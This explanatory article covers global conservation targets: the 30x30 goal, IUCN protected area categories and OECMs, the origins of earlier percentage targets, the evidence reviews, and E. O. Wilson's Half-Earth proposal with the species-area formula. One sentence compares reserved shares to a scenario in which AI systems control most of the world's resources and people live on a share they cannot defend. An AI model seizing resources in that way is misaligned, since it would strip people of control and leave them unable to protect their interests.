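# Reserving land for nonhuman life: the 30x30 target and the Half-Earth proposal

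## What it means to reserve land for nature

The 30x30 target is an international commitment to conserve at least 30 percent of the world's land, inland waters and sea by 2030. Governments adopted it in Montreal in December 2022 as Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a plan of four goals and 23 targets meant to halt and reverse the loss of species and habitats. Half-Earth is a 2016 proposal by the American biologist E. O. Wilson to dedicate half of the planet's surface to nature. Both would set aside a fraction of the Earth mainly for living things other than people.

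When a government decides what happens to a river valley, farmers, mining companies and towns can lobby, sue, offer money or threaten to vote somebody out, but otters and oaks cannot. A non-bargaining party is a being or group that has something at stake in an agreement but cannot negotiate, threaten or walk away. A reserved share is the fraction of a resource that others set aside for such a party. Many people speak up for wildlife, some very effectively, but they use their own time and influence and can stop whenever they like.

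### The treaty

Governments discuss the size of the share mainly through the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 UN treaty. Almost every country belongs to it, but the United States signed and never ratified it. Member states, called Parties, meet about every two years at a Conference of the Parties (COP). The Montreal meeting was COP15.

Parties reach decisions by consensus, and a country that misses a target faces no penalty. Each Party writes its own national biodiversity strategy, sets its own national targets and reports on its own progress.

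### Protected areas

The protected area is the oldest tool for reserving land for nature. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a membership body of governments and conservation groups, defines it as a place with clear boundaries that is recognised, dedicated and managed for "the long-term conservation of nature". The UN and many national governments treat the IUCN's classification as the standard. Under its guidelines, conserving nature must be the main objective and take priority when it conflicts with other goals. Long-term means in perpetuity, so a temporary fishing closure or a field that a farmer leaves alone under a short grant does not qualify.

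What people may do inside varies enormously. IUCN sorts protected areas into six categories according to what their managers are trying to achieve.

| Category | Purpose | What people may do there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia, strict nature reserve; Ib, wilderness area | Keep ecosystems as undisturbed as possible | Ia: little beyond research and monitoring. Ib: travel on foot or by boat, and live traditionally at low density | Wolong Nature Reserve, China (Ia) |
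| II, national park | Protect a large, working ecosystem | Visit, with trails, roads and lodges | Yellowstone National Park, United States |
| III, natural monument | Protect one feature, such as a cave or an ancient grove | Visit, often in large numbers | Yozgat Camligi National Park, Turkey |
| IV, habitat or species management area | Protect particular species or habitats | Visit; managers often step in, for instance by cutting vegetation | Sundarbans National Park, Bangladesh |
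| V, protected landscape | Maintain a landscape that people and nature shaped together | Live, farm, manage forests, run tourism | Snowdonia National Park, Wales |
| VI, protected area with sustainable use | Conserve a natural area while people use its resources | Hunt, graze animals and gather forest products, below industrial scale | Expedition National Park, Australia |

Five of the six examples have "national park" in their names, so the name is a poor guide to the rules that apply. IUCN notes that some national parks are not protected areas. The differences matter because every category counts equally toward 30 percent. A country could in principle reach the target with parks like Snowdonia, where sheep farms and villages carry on as before, or with strict reserves that almost nobody may enter, and report the same number.

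IUCN insists that the categories are not a ranking, and excluding people does not always help wildlife. On islands in Finland's Archipelago National Park, for example, managers maintain traditional farming methods because the meadow species there depend on them. Other uses, such as mining, are hard to defend on those grounds. In 2000 IUCN's members recommended that governments ban mining in categories I to IV, and accept it in V and VI only where it was localized and compatible with the area's objectives. The recommendation is not binding, and when IUCN published its guidelines only some governments had such a ban.

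A protected area's category also records only what its managers intend, not whether they succeed. A strict nature reserve keeps that category even if it has no rangers.

### Places that conserve nature by other means

Some land benefits wildlife unintentionally, such as a military base or sacred forest that keeps the public out. In 2010, the CBD's Parties made room for such places under the term "other effective area-based conservation measures" (OECMs), which they defined in 2018. An OECM is a place outside protected areas that conserves biodiversity over the long term, whatever its main purpose, whereas a protected area must have conservation as its objective.

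One case in IUCN's *Guidance on other effective area-based conservation measures (OECMs)* (2026) is the North Tyndal Protected Water Area in Nova Scotia, Canada. The town of Amherst created the area under a provincial regulation in 1989 to protect the groundwater it relies on. The rules keep native vegetation intact and prohibit harmful land uses, which also helps the animals that move along the narrow isthmus between Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. The area has had OECM status since 2018.

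Even the CBD's guidance note on Target 3 is inconsistent about OECMs. It defines them correctly but then adds that their primary objective must be good outcomes for biodiversity, which would exclude North Tyndal and every military base.

A more serious worry is that recognition as an OECM normally changes nothing about who owns a site or how they manage it. When a government adds an existing water reserve to its total, the national percentage rises but the reserve's management stays the same. IUCN responds that recognition can later bring funding, political support and stronger legal protection, which is plausible but depends on somebody providing them. The label could also go to places of little value to wildlife. IUCN tries to prevent this by steering most working forests and fisheries toward the framework's Target 10, which covers sustainable production. Hazin and Fitzsimons (2026), in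 *IUCN WCPA Technical Note 26*, go further and propose independent assessment of both the sites and the national rules for choosing them.

### The wording of Target 3

Target 3, a single sentence of about a hundred words produced by long bargaining, sets a figure of "at least 30 per cent". This applies separately to land (including inland waters) and to the sea. The figure is global, so it does not oblige each country to reserve 30 percent of its own territory, and some countries may need to protect more because they hold more of the important habitat.

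Most of the target's other wording is about the quality of the areas conserved. They should include "areas of particular importance for biodiversity", and the whole system has to be "ecologically representative", meaning it should contain adequate samples of every kind of ecosystem, not just forests or mountains. The areas must be "effectively conserved and managed". They must also be "well-connected", since animals migrate and a warming climate will push many species out of the places where they live now. Any use of natural resources inside them has to be "fully consistent with conservation outcomes".

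Land that looks empty on a conservation map is often inhabited. Governments have repeatedly created parks by taking land or access away from local communities, and they have often not listened to Indigenous peoples. Target 3 therefore requires the areas to be "equitably governed". According to the CBD's guidance, this means that the people affected take part in decisions and that costs and benefits are shared fairly. The target also calls for "recognizing and respecting the rights of indigenous peoples and local communities", and it mentions "indigenous and traditional territories" alongside protected areas and OECMs. The CBD's guidance treats indigenous and traditional territories as a third way to reach the 30 percent, although the Parties have never defined the term. *Target 03*, a guide from the Indigenous rights organisation Forest Peoples Programme, says the target could repeat the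 harms of top-down parks or win recognition for territories that their inhabitants already look after.

### Four questions about any reserved share

Anyone reserving land for nature has to decide what share of land to reserve, which land to include, what people may do there, and who can take the land back.

Size gets most of the attention because it is easy to state and check, but a percentage target also depends on the area it applies to. Thirty percent of the planet can include all of one habitat and none of another. Protecting thirty percent of every country, or of every type of ecosystem, would be much more demanding.

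Reserving a large share of land can be worth little if the land is poorly chosen. Whoever divides the land has an incentive to give up the parts they want least. Governments have often placed reserves where they did not conflict with other human needs, according to Protected Planet (2024), the official UN and IUCN review of progress on Target 3. As a result, mountains, ice fields and tundra have been better protected than fertile lowlands.

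Protected areas like Wolong differ from those like Snowdonia in what people may do inside them, and the difference is starker at sea. In August 2024, protected and conserved areas covered 8.4 percent of the ocean, but only 2.8 percent of the ocean lay in areas that allow no extraction or only light extraction.

Whoever reserves land for nature can usually take it back. Governments can permit new uses in a reserve, redraw its boundary or abolish it. Conservationists call this protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement, or PADDD. Protection can also depend on a lease, as it does at Los Amigos, an OECM in the Peruvian Amazon. Los Amigos covers 145,700 hectares and has 12 species of primate, and IUCN reports that the conservation group that runs it has achieved zero deforestation there. According to IUCN's glossary, an OECM should conserve biodiversity in perpetuity, but the group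 holds the land on a 40-year lease from the Peruvian government that dates from around 2000. Peru may well renew the lease in the 2040s.

People who think about advanced AI ask the same four questions, sometimes with humans in the monkeys' position. If AI systems came to control most of the world's resources, people might have to live on a share they could not defend. And if people create AI systems whose interests matter but who cannot bargain, somebody will have to set a share for those systems too.

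### Coverage and effectiveness

Coverage is the percentage of land or sea that officially counts as protected or conserved. The figure comes from two global databases that the UN Environment Programme's conservation monitoring centre manages, largely with data from governments. Effectiveness is the difference between what happens to nature under protection and what would have happened without it. An area can add to coverage even if protecting it has no effect on nature.

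Take two invented countries of 100,000 square kilometres each. Rockland draws its reserves around high, stony ground that hardly anyone wants. Riverland puts its reserves in lowland forest, right in the path of expanding farms. Twenty years later the accounts look like this, in square kilometres:

| | Rockland | Riverland |
|---|---|---|
| Land in reserves | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Coverage | 30 percent | 30 percent |
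| Habitat that the reserves lost over 20 years | 100 | 3,000 |
| Habitat that the same land would have lost without protection | 300 | 12,000 |
| Habitat that protection saved | 200 | 9,000 |

The two countries have equal coverage, but Riverland's reserves saved 45 times as much habitat as Rockland's. Someone who judged the reserves only by their final condition would wrongly conclude that Rockland's had saved more, because they are 99.7 percent intact and Riverland's are only 90 percent intact. Good condition is weak evidence of good protection when nothing was threatening the land to begin with.

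People in the field do not always use "effective" in this sense. *A Guide to Inclusive, Equitable and Effective Implementation of Target 3*, a 2023 handbook from the conservation charity WWF and IUCN's commission on protected areas (WCPA), defines effectiveness as achieving a desired result, which usually means meeting an area's stated objectives. Rockland would easily pass that test. WWF and IUCN WCPA also acknowledge that a country could reach 30 percent without significantly benefiting biodiversity.

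Rockland's reserves still have some value, because someone may one day find copper under the rock, and a legal boundary set before the discovery could then matter a great deal. Riverland's 9,000 may be too high, because farmers who cannot clear the reserves may clear forest somewhere else instead. In a real country, nobody would know the exact figures in the fourth row of the table. Researchers have to estimate how much habitat would have disappeared without protection, usually by measuring what happened to similar unprotected land.

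## The 10, 12 and 17 percent targets and the evidence for larger ones

Several smaller targets preceded the 30 percent target, and none of them came from a calculation of how much land wildlife needs. *A Review of Evidence for Area-Based Conservation Targets* (Woodley, Locke and colleagues, 2019) traces the first, 10 percent, to the Third World Congress on National Parks, which met in Bali in October 1982. The people who chose that figure wanted to protect a sample of each of the Earth's ecosystems, but they did not work out how big a sample has to be for the animals in it to survive.

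The 12 percent target goes back to the United Nations' *Our Common Future* (1987), known as the Brundtland report. Its chapter on species says that countries were managing nearly 4 percent of the world's land for conservation and that professional opinion favoured at least tripling the total. That makes about 12 percent, though the chapter never gives the figure. The report cited the proceedings of the Bali congress for this professional opinion, so the 10 and 12 percent targets have much the same origin. The report's figures are also inconsistent. It put the world's protected areas at a little over 4 million square kilometres, which is closer to 3 percent of the land, and tripling that gives about 9 percent.

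The commission did not think parks on this scale would be enough. It warned that clearing half of the Amazon forest might dry out the half that was left. Locke (2013) writes in *Nature Needs Half* that tripling the protected area looked adequate at the time because people expected sustainable development to protect nature everywhere else.

In 1992 the next parks congress asked for at least 10 percent of each biome (a broad type of habitat, such as tundra or tropical rainforest) to be protected by 2000. According to PRB, a population research organisation, people later applied the figure to the world as a whole and to individual countries. That made the target much easier to meet, since extra protection in one biome could now make up for too little in another.

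The CBD's Parties adopted 20 goals for 2020 at COP10, held in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010. The goals are called the Aichi Targets, after the surrounding prefecture. Target 11 called for conserving at least 17 percent of land and inland waters and 10 percent of coastal and marine areas. The percentages were still open on the last day of the meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 18–29 October 2010* (2010). Delegates settled them in a compromise package, along with the wording on forests and financing. Financing had been the harder subject, and Liberia had said there was no need to discuss the plan without an agreement on it.

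Several governments and environmental groups wanted to protect more than 10 percent of the sea. ICSF (2021), an organisation that supports small-scale fishing communities, reports that the figure stayed at 10 because some countries, particularly developing ones, had reservations. Woodley and colleagues say the Parties set both percentages "arbitrarily", as interim goals that looked achievable. Such goals can be reasonable without being evidence of how much land is enough.

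### What became of Aichi Target 11

Target 11 also had requirements about quality, much like those in today's Target 3. In *Area-based conservation in the 21st century*, Maxwell, Cazalis and colleagues assessed protected areas' progress on several of these requirements. One of their measures used ecoregions, which are large areas with distinct sets of species and habitats. One widely used map divides the land into 846 of them. Another measure used Key Biodiversity Areas, which are sites that contribute significantly to the survival of biodiversity worldwide. Researchers have identified more than 15,000 of these sites.

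| Measure | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and fresh water in protected areas, excluding Antarctica | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| Ocean in protected areas | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| Threatened species with enough of their range protected | 18.9% | 21.7% |
| Land ecoregions with at least 17 percent protected | 38.8% | 42.6% |
| Marine ecoregions with at least 10 percent protected | 31.8% | 45.7% |
| Average protection of Key Biodiversity Areas on land | 43.6% | 45.9% |

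Protected coverage of the ocean more than doubled, but hardly any of the measures on land changed by more than a few percentage points. About one in eight of the 12,056 threatened species that Maxwell and colleagues assessed had no protected habitat.

A later UN count, published in May 2021, included OECMs and found 22.5 million square kilometres of protected or conserved land and 28.1 million of sea. That was just under 17 percent of the world's roughly 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica and less than 8 percent of the ocean. One news report's headline, *World meets protected areas target, quality needs improving* (2021), therefore overstated the result.

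The requirement for effective management is the hardest to judge, because hardly anyone measured it. *Essential indicators for measuring area-based conservation effectiveness*, by Geldmann, Deguignet and colleagues, reports that the official database on management effectiveness covered only about 10 percent of protected areas. For those, it recorded only whether someone had assessed them, not how their wildlife was doing, which Geldmann and colleagues compare to tracking poverty by counting bank accounts.

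Some of the gaps remained after the target expired. Maxwell and colleagues found that 33 percent of Key Biodiversity Areas had no protection in 2019. Five years later, the *Protected Planet Report 2024 Executive Summary* found that 32 percent were entirely outside protected and conserved areas. By then, a quarter of ecoregions were more than 30 percent protected, but many others were still poorly covered.

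### Why a target for area favours unwanted land

Governments tend to reserve the land they want least, and a percentage target encourages this because every square kilometre counts equally toward it. Protecting a farming valley may require a government to buy out landowners, give up tax revenue and fight court cases, whereas creating a reserve on a cold plateau may require little more than a signature.

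Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff tested for this pattern in 2009 by comparing protected with unprotected land in 147 countries. Most national networks tended to cover land that was higher, steeper and further from roads and cities, where people were unlikely to farm or build. Other researchers have since found the same pattern at sea. Woodley and colleagues call such places "residual", meaning the large, cheap areas left over after people have chosen sites for every other use.

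Governments continued this habit during the Aichi decade. Maxwell and colleagues found that about a third of the land protected between 2010 and 2019 was in dry or desert ecoregions, which have relatively few species and were already well represented. They also found that marine protected areas covered an average of 31.2 percent of the national waters that yield the least fish per square kilometre, but only 9.8 percent of those that yield the most. However, another fifth of the newly protected land was in tropical and subtropical grassland, a badly threatened biome.

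*Protected area targets post-2020* (Visconti, Butchart and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate by Oscar Venter and colleagues that governments could adequately protect 30 times more species on the same amount of land if they placed reserves where underrepresented threatened species live. The comparison holds area constant but not cost, and good lowland is expensive.

Remote land also has some value for wildlife. More than half of the world's remaining wilderness overlaps with the range of at least one threatened species, according to Maxwell and colleagues. But wilderness and Key Biodiversity Areas are mostly different places, and only 1.2 percent of the Earth's surface is both. A government that protects only wilderness will miss most of the sites where species are concentrated.

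### How scientists estimate the area needed

The most common method is systematic conservation planning, which builds up a total from a list of things worth protecting. Take an invented island of 1,000 square kilometres. A planner has divided it into ten equal squares in a row, A to J, and surveyors have found four rare species:

| Species | Squares where it lives |
|---|---|
| Frog | A, B |
| Orchid | B, C |
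| Crane | C, F |
| Beetle | H |

The planner first chooses the features to protect. Here they are species, but they could also be types of forest, caves or stores of carbon. The planner then sets an amount for each feature, here at least one square per species. Finally, the planner finds the smallest set of squares that meets all of those amounts. Square B has the frog and the orchid, C has the crane, and H has the beetle. Two squares cannot cover all four species, so the answer is three squares, or 30 percent of the island. In a real plan, with thousands of squares and species, a computer does the searching.

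The 30 percent figure depends on which species were surveyed and how many squares are reserved for each, not on the island alone. If the surveyors hadn't looked for beetles, the answer would be 20 percent. A more cautious planner might reserve two squares for every species that has two, in case of fire or disease, which would take A, B, C, F and H, or 50 percent.

The size of the squares matters just as much. Suppose the surveys were coarser and the planner had only five squares of 200 square kilometres each: AB, CD, EF, GH and IJ. The frog needs AB, the crane needs CD or EF, and the beetle needs GH. The planner now needs three of the five squares, so the answer doubles to 60 percent even though no animal has moved. Very small squares can make the answer too low. With squares of one square kilometre, the planner could cover all four species with four squares, or 0.4 percent of the island,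 but a population of cranes would not last long on one square kilometre.

Both effects are large in real studies. Woodley and colleagues summarise a 2001 study by Ana Rodrigues and Kevin Gaston that used map cells of roughly 12,000 square kilometres. At that scale, including every plant species at least once would take 74.3 percent of the world's land, compared with only 7.7 percent for higher vertebrates. Plants need much more land because they have far more species, many of which live in only one small region. Rodrigues and Gaston concluded that no single minimum percentage could suit every country. Tropical countries with many species found nowhere else might need up to 75 percent.

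Another method is to estimate how much of an ecosystem can disappear before the rest stops working. The Amazon forest produces much of its own rain, and some researchers predict that losing 40 percent of its trees would turn the basin irreversibly into savannah, so at least 60 percent would have to stay. Thomas Lovejoy and Carlos Nobre put the minimum at 75 to 80 percent, because fire and climate change make the forest more fragile. In Canada, government scientists calculated that at least 65 percent of a woodland caribou range must remain undisturbed for the herd to have a 60 percent chance of persisting. A few researchers, including E. O. Wilson, have instead used the species-area relationship, the tendency of larger areas to hold more species.

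### What the reviews found

Leona Svancara and colleagues published the first big comparison in 2005. They collected 222 conservation targets from 159 articles and separated those based on evidence from those that came from policy. The evidence-based targets were nearly three times as high on average. Targets from conservation assessments, which mostly resemble the island exercise, averaged about 31 percent, and those from studies of ecological thresholds averaged about 42 percent.

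In 2015 Stuart Butchart and colleagues calculated the smallest area of land that would meet Aichi Target 11's requirements about quality, including representation of ecoregions, important sites, and species whose extinction risk experts had assessed. They arrived at 27.9 percent, about 11 percentage points more than the target's 17 percent, even if governments chose every site perfectly. They thought the true figure was probably higher, because they had left out many species and all of the services that ecosystems provide to people.

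In 2016, Bethan O'Leary and colleagues reviewed 144 studies to check whether protecting 10 percent of the sea was enough to meet six objectives, such as protecting biodiversity, connecting populations and avoiding the collapse of fisheries. It was enough in 3 percent of the studies, and 30 percent coverage was enough in 44 percent of them. The average coverage needed across the studies was 37 percent. Protecting half of the sea would most likely satisfy 81 percent of the studies. Woodley and colleagues write instead that 81 percent required more than half, but that is impossible if 30 percent was enough in 44 percent of them. Two of the six objectives were good fishing yields and satisfied stakeholders, so the results partly reflect human interests as well as what fish need.

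Plans for individual regions tend to give the highest numbers, partly because they draw on better data and allow for large carnivores. One plan for the southern Rocky Mountains covered 62 percent of the ecoregion, and another for Greater Yellowstone covered 70 percent. In the Rocky Mountain plan, only 26 percent of the ecoregion was in core reserves. Much of the rest of the 62 percent was corridors between the cores or land where people could carry on with compatible uses, so the plan did not require the whole area to become parks.

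The same caution applies to the best-known recent estimate, published by James Allan and colleagues in 2022. They added up existing protected areas, Key Biodiversity Areas and ecologically intact land, then found the least additional land needed to adequately represent the remaining species and ecoregions. The total was 64 million square kilometres, or 44 percent of the world's land, where more than 1.8 billion people live. They described all of it as needing "conservation attention", which could mean anything from a strict reserve to a land-use rule.

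Woodley and colleagues reviewed this literature before the negotiations that led to Montreal. They searched for English-language work published since 1980, scanned 1,656 papers and kept 70. They concluded that the literature supports protecting at least 30 percent of land and sea, and up to 70 percent or more, and defended 50 percent as a midpoint.

The lower end of that range is well supported. None of the 70 papers argued that a low percentage would be enough, and every serious attempt at a calculation gave a figure above 17 percent. The midpoint has much weaker support. The results differ mainly because the studies aim to protect different things at different scales, so the middle of their range doesn't estimate any single quantity. The review also states in its discussion that no estimate was under 30 percent, but its table includes Butchart's 27.9 percent. Harvey Locke, the review's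 second author, had co-founded the Nature Needs Half movement, which campaigns for the same figure that the review calls a midpoint.

For a companion study, *Area-Based Conservation Beyond 2020*, Woodley, Bhola and colleagues (2019) surveyed conservation scientists by sending a questionnaire to more than 2,000 email addresses through the newsletters of the Society for Conservation Biology. They report 335 responses from 81 countries, although the review gives 363 for what appears to be the same survey. Eighty percent of respondents thought that protecting 17 percent of land and 10 percent of sea was too little, 17 percent thought it was about right, and 3 percent thought it was more than necessary.

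The survey is good evidence that specialists found the Aichi percentages too low, but poor evidence for any particular replacement. People who answer such emails probably also care more about the subject than those who don't. Woodley and colleagues' summary describes very strong support for targets "in the order of 50 per cent of the Earth", but the questionnaire did not ask for a number. It described campaigns for half of the Earth and for 30 percent of the oceans, then asked how far people agreed with "large percentage area-based targets". Seventy-six percent agreed, and they could have included people who favoured 25 percent.

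### Whether a percentage can be scientific

Some critics think conservationists are passing off their values as science. Counsell (2022), in *Conservationists claim that their aim to place thirty per cent of the planet...*, examined the evidence for the 30 percent target and found it "much less clear" than supporters suggest. The ecologist George Wilhere has questioned whether percentage targets are based on science at all.

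They have a point, as the caribou example shows. Biologists can estimate that leaving 65 percent of a range undisturbed gives a herd a 60 percent chance of sustaining itself, but they cannot determine from fieldwork whether that chance is high enough. Someone who insists on a 90 percent chance needs more land than someone who would accept 40 percent. Every number in the reviews depends on a similar judgement, usually made when the planner sets an amount for each feature.

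In *How percentage-protected targets can support positive biodiversity outcomes*, Carroll and Noss (2022) accept most of this but deny that it is damaging. They compare biodiversity targets to climate targets. Scientists describe what 1.5°C or 2°C of warming would do, governments decide how much harm to tolerate, and scientists then work out how far emissions must fall. The governments' decision is a value judgement, but no one concludes that the emissions figure is unscientific. Similarly, a society might decide to keep viable populations of all its native species, and scientists could then estimate the area required. According to Carroll and Noss, regional plans with goals like that call for keeping roughly 25 to 75 percent of an ecoregion natural, through strict protection or other management.

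This is a good answer to the charge that values make a target unscientific, but a less accurate description of what governments did. In Nagoya they settled on percentages that looked achievable, as part of a package with several unrelated disputes, rather than agreeing on an outcome and then asking scientists how much area it required. Carroll and Noss themselves make a political judgement when they defend 30 percent by 2030 as perhaps the most that societies can manage in a decade, though probably inadequate in the long run.

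Carroll and Noss acknowledge another weakness in the analogy. A global total makes sense for carbon dioxide because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but a hectare of Madagascar and a hectare of Greenland are not interchangeable. They regard global percentages as rough generalisations that are useful until every ecoregion has its own plan.

Whether a given percentage is enough also depends on what happens to the land outside the reserves. Carroll and Noss distinguish a "30+0" world, where everything beyond the reserves is lost to nature, from a "30+70" world, where people manage the rest so that wildlife can live there too. Few people who cite the 30 percent figure say which world they assume, though it might be ample in the second world but far too little in the first.

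Values could also have led the scientists to propose lower numbers. Reed Noss and other conservation biologists argued in 2012 that their profession had failed to propose a bold goal because the figures seemed too high for the public to accept.

### Targets for outcomes instead of area

Visconti and colleagues wanted to drop the percentage target altogether. They argued that it encourages governments to protect the wrong places and lets them replace a reserve with an equal area of worse land. It also counts a degraded forest the same as an intact one, and a park with no staff the same as a well-run one.

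Their alternative was a target to document, retain and restore the value of every site of global significance for biodiversity. A site's value means the populations, habitats or processes that made it significant. Monitors would compare each of these with a reference level, then report the average shortfall and the proportion below that level.

The worked example is the wetlands of western Almería in Spain, which qualify because of two birds, Audouin's gull and the endangered white-headed duck. The reference levels from the mid-1990s were about 2,000 gulls and 61 breeding pairs of ducks. Later counts were 1,700 and 52, both about 15 percent below the reference levels, so the site would fail. It would still count in full toward an area target if Spain had protected the whole wetland.

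Governments would find it much harder to meet an outcome target of this kind just by drawing lines on a map, but the target has gaps. Researchers have not finished identifying the important sites, and 83 percent of the Key Biodiversity Areas found so far are bird areas. A government could fail only on sites that somebody had surveyed, so the target would not protect beetles that live elsewhere. The target also measures the state of a site, not how effectively it is protected. Visconti and colleagues deliberately left effectiveness out because the extra work of estimating it might deter governments. Reserves like Rockland's would therefore pass easily, and a well-run reserve could fail because its gulls were dying somewhere else.

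Martine Maron and her colleagues took a middle position, according to the University of Queensland's *Bolder targets needed to protect nature for people's sake* (2018). They proposed area targets for how much of the world's natural systems to retain overall, with specific amounts for purposes such as storing carbon and keeping watersheds healthy.

Defenders of percentages reply that a simple number gets governments to act. In their review, Woodley and colleagues claim "strong evidence" that percentage targets increase national efforts, and Carroll and Noss point out that the world's protected area roughly tripled within a few decades. Visconti and colleagues say there is no such evidence, and that governments added protected areas half as fast between 2010 and 2014, just after adopting the Aichi Targets, as in the five years before. Neither trend settles whether targets spur governments to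 act, because the targets applied to nearly every country at once, leaving almost none for comparison, and many governments had been creating parks long before anyone in Bali suggested 10 percent.

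## The Half-Earth proposal

The targets that governments had adopted by 2010 were all far below the half of the planet that some biologists wanted to protect. Ecologists had been proposing that fraction since 1972, for quite different reasons, although people usually credit it to E. O. Wilson.

The brothers Eugene and Howard Odum were the first to propose keeping half of the land natural, according to *An Ecoregion-Based Approach to Protecting Half the Terrestrial Realm* (Dinerstein, Olson and colleagues, 2017). They wanted this for the sake of people. Their paper *Natural Areas as Necessary Components of Man's Total Environment* (1972) describes nature as a "life support system" that runs without money or fuel from the human economy, whereas developed land costs more to maintain the more intensively people use it. The Odums counted "moderately used forests, grasslands, rivers, estuaries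 and oceans" as natural, so their half could have included woods where people cut timber.

Others arrived at a figure of about half in different ways. In 1994 Reed Noss and Allen Cooperrider concluded that most regions need to protect 25 to 75 percent of their area, a range with a midpoint of 50 percent. A few years later Wilson wrote "Half the world for humanity, half for the rest of life", which Locke calls a poetic suggestion. The tropical ecologist John Terborgh observed in 2006 that people had already degraded half of the world and proposed protecting the other half. In northern Canada, a land-use plan that drew on Dehcho elders' knowledge of the forests and mountains along the Mackenzie River called for conserving more than half of the region.

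Noss and colleagues made 50 percent an explicit global target in *Bolder Thinking For Conservation* (2012). They compared earlier estimates, found that scientific studies tended to call for protecting 25 to 75 percent of a typical region, and chose a figure slightly above the midpoint to allow for error. One of those estimates came from Noss and Cooperrider's 1994 book, so the two works do not independently support the same number. Locke's *Nature Needs Half* followed a year later and cited both. Locke preferred "half" to "50 per cent" because the percentage sounded like a formula that would apply everywhere.

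Dinerstein and colleagues call the agreement between the Odums' reasoning and the research on species "a striking example of convergence". The convergence is less striking because these writers defined the half differently. The Odums included moderately used forest, Noss and colleagues meant land where conservation is a primary objective, and Terborgh meant whatever land was left.

### What Wilson proposed

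The journalist Tony Hiss coined the name "Half-Earth" in 2014, and Wilson took it as the title of a book. *Half-Earth* (2016) centrally claims that reserving half of the planet's surface would stabilise more than 80 percent of its species: "At one-half and above, life on Earth enters the safe zone". Wilson also made a psychological argument. Conservationists had been working through an endless list of endangered species and habitats, and he thought people needed a goal they could reach, a victory and "not just news that progress is being made". He told Kimbrough (2021) more bluntly, in *Half-Earth, conservation and hope*, that "we are winning battles in a losing war".

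In an essay from the same year, also called *Half-Earth*, Wilson explained that the reserved half would consist of scattered pieces, from the great deserts and forests down to restored patches of a few hectares, rather than a hemisphere or whole continents. Owners would keep their land, and people could still visit. Wilson expected space to become available as population growth slowed and technology reduced the area needed to supply each person. In *Saving Half the Planet for Nature Isn't As Crazy As It Seems*, he told Worrall (2016) that countries could close all the waters beyond their national zones to fishing. Those waters make up more than half of the ocean, and Wilson cited two studies which suggested that fisheries as a whole would gain because coastal catches would improve.

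Wilson described the half to be reserved in different ways. In *A Conversation With E.O. Wilson* (Mark, 2019), he spoke of reserving half of the land "that contains substantial amounts of native-born flora and fauna". *A Global Deal For Nature* (Dinerstein, Vynne and colleagues, 2019) reports that less than half of the world's land is still intact. If Wilson meant half of the intact land, he was asking for less than a quarter of all land. He was probably speaking loosely, but the difference between that and half of all land is larger than the 17 percent target that governments set in Nagoya.

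### Whether people would have to leave

Wilson told the journalist Jeremy Hance (2017), "You don't need to move anybody out", although in the same answer he said that a park "with no disturbance" was best. In Hance's *Could We Set Aside Half the Earth for Nature?* (2016), Wilson included Indigenous territories in the protected half and said Indigenous people "are often the best protectors" of their own land. His models included the Mobile-Tensaw Delta in Alabama, which the US government recognised as a natural landmark in the 1970s without asking anyone to move, and the preserve beside Great Sand Dunes National Park in Colorado, where people may hunt and fish.

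Readers disagreed about whether the plan would displace people. TIME said it could mean asking people to sell or trade their land. A 2017 commentary on the environmental news site Mongabay compared it to the management of World Heritage Sites and said no one would need to be removed. The social scientists Robert Fletcher and Bram Büscher, whom Hance quotes, thought it would mean "forcibly herding a drastically reduced human population into increasingly crowded urban areas".

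Wilson never asked for that. He told Worrall that landmark status brings "no change in ownership or rules against using this land", and that owners would look after their land out of pride. But a place with no rules does not meet IUCN's definition of a protected area, and an owner who took less pride in it could drain it. Wilson's prediction about species assumes that the reserved half remains habitat. The proposal might save very few species if its rules affect nobody, but rules strict enough to guarantee that the land remains habitat would affect a great many people.

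### The species-area relationship

Wilson's 80 percent comes from one of the oldest regularities in ecology. Larger islands nearly always have more species than smaller ones, but the number of species rises more slowly than the area. In 1921 Olof Arrhenius, a Swedish botanist, described the pattern with a formula that ecologists still use:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species and A is the area. Researchers find the constants c and z by fitting the formula to their counts. The constant c depends on the place and the kind of life, and is higher for rainforest trees than for desert trees. The exponent z describes how steeply the number of species rises with area. If z were 1, doubling the area would double the number of species, and if z were 0, area would make no difference. Wilson used 0.25, a common value, which makes the number of species proportional to the fourth root of the area.

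In the 1960s Wilson and the ecologist Robert MacArthur had proposed an explanation, the theory of island biogeography. New species keep arriving on an island while others die out, and the number of species settles where the two processes balance. Larger islands have more species because they support larger populations, which are less likely to die out. Wilson and MacArthur realised that a nature reserve surrounded by farmland is also a kind of island.

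To predict what happens when habitat shrinks, ecologists run the formula in reverse. Suppose people keep a fraction a of a region and destroy the rest. The share of species that remains is

S(aA) / S(A) = c(aA)^z / cA^z = a^z

The c cancels out, so the calculation doesn't require the original number of species in the region. For half of the area and a z of 0.25, the fraction of species that remains is 0.5^0.25, or 0.84. The table gives the percentage of species that remain for other fractions of the area and other values of z.

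| Area kept | z = 0.15 | z = 0.25 | z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 56% | 45% |
| 17% | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| 30% | 83% | 74% | 66% |
| 50% | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| 81% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The choice of z matters about as much as the choice of target. Keeping 30 percent of the area when z is 0.15 saves nearly the same share of species as keeping half when z is 0.25.

The returns from reserving more land diminish smoothly, with no threshold at 50 percent or elsewhere beyond which life would be safe. With a z of 0.25, increasing the reserved area from 10 to 20 percent saves another 11 percent of species. Going from 40 to 50 percent saves another 4.6 percent, and going from 50 to 60 saves 3.9. By the same formula, a world that kept half of its habitat would eventually lose 16 percent of its species, or 1.6 million if there are about 10 million, the estimate that Wilson gave Worrall. Saving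 95 percent of species would require reserving 81 percent of the area.

The choice of half therefore needs a further reason. Wilson told Mark that half was attractive partly because it is easy to remember. He had also started from the share of species he wanted to save, having decided that "80 percent or maybe 85 percent sounds pretty good". Saving 80 percent of species takes 41 percent of the area and saving 85 percent takes 52 percent, so half is the obvious round number. Carroll and Noss defend a similar procedure, in which society chooses an outcome and scientists estimate the area it requires, but Wilson chose the outcome himself. The term "safe zone" is also misleading, because one species in six would still be lost.

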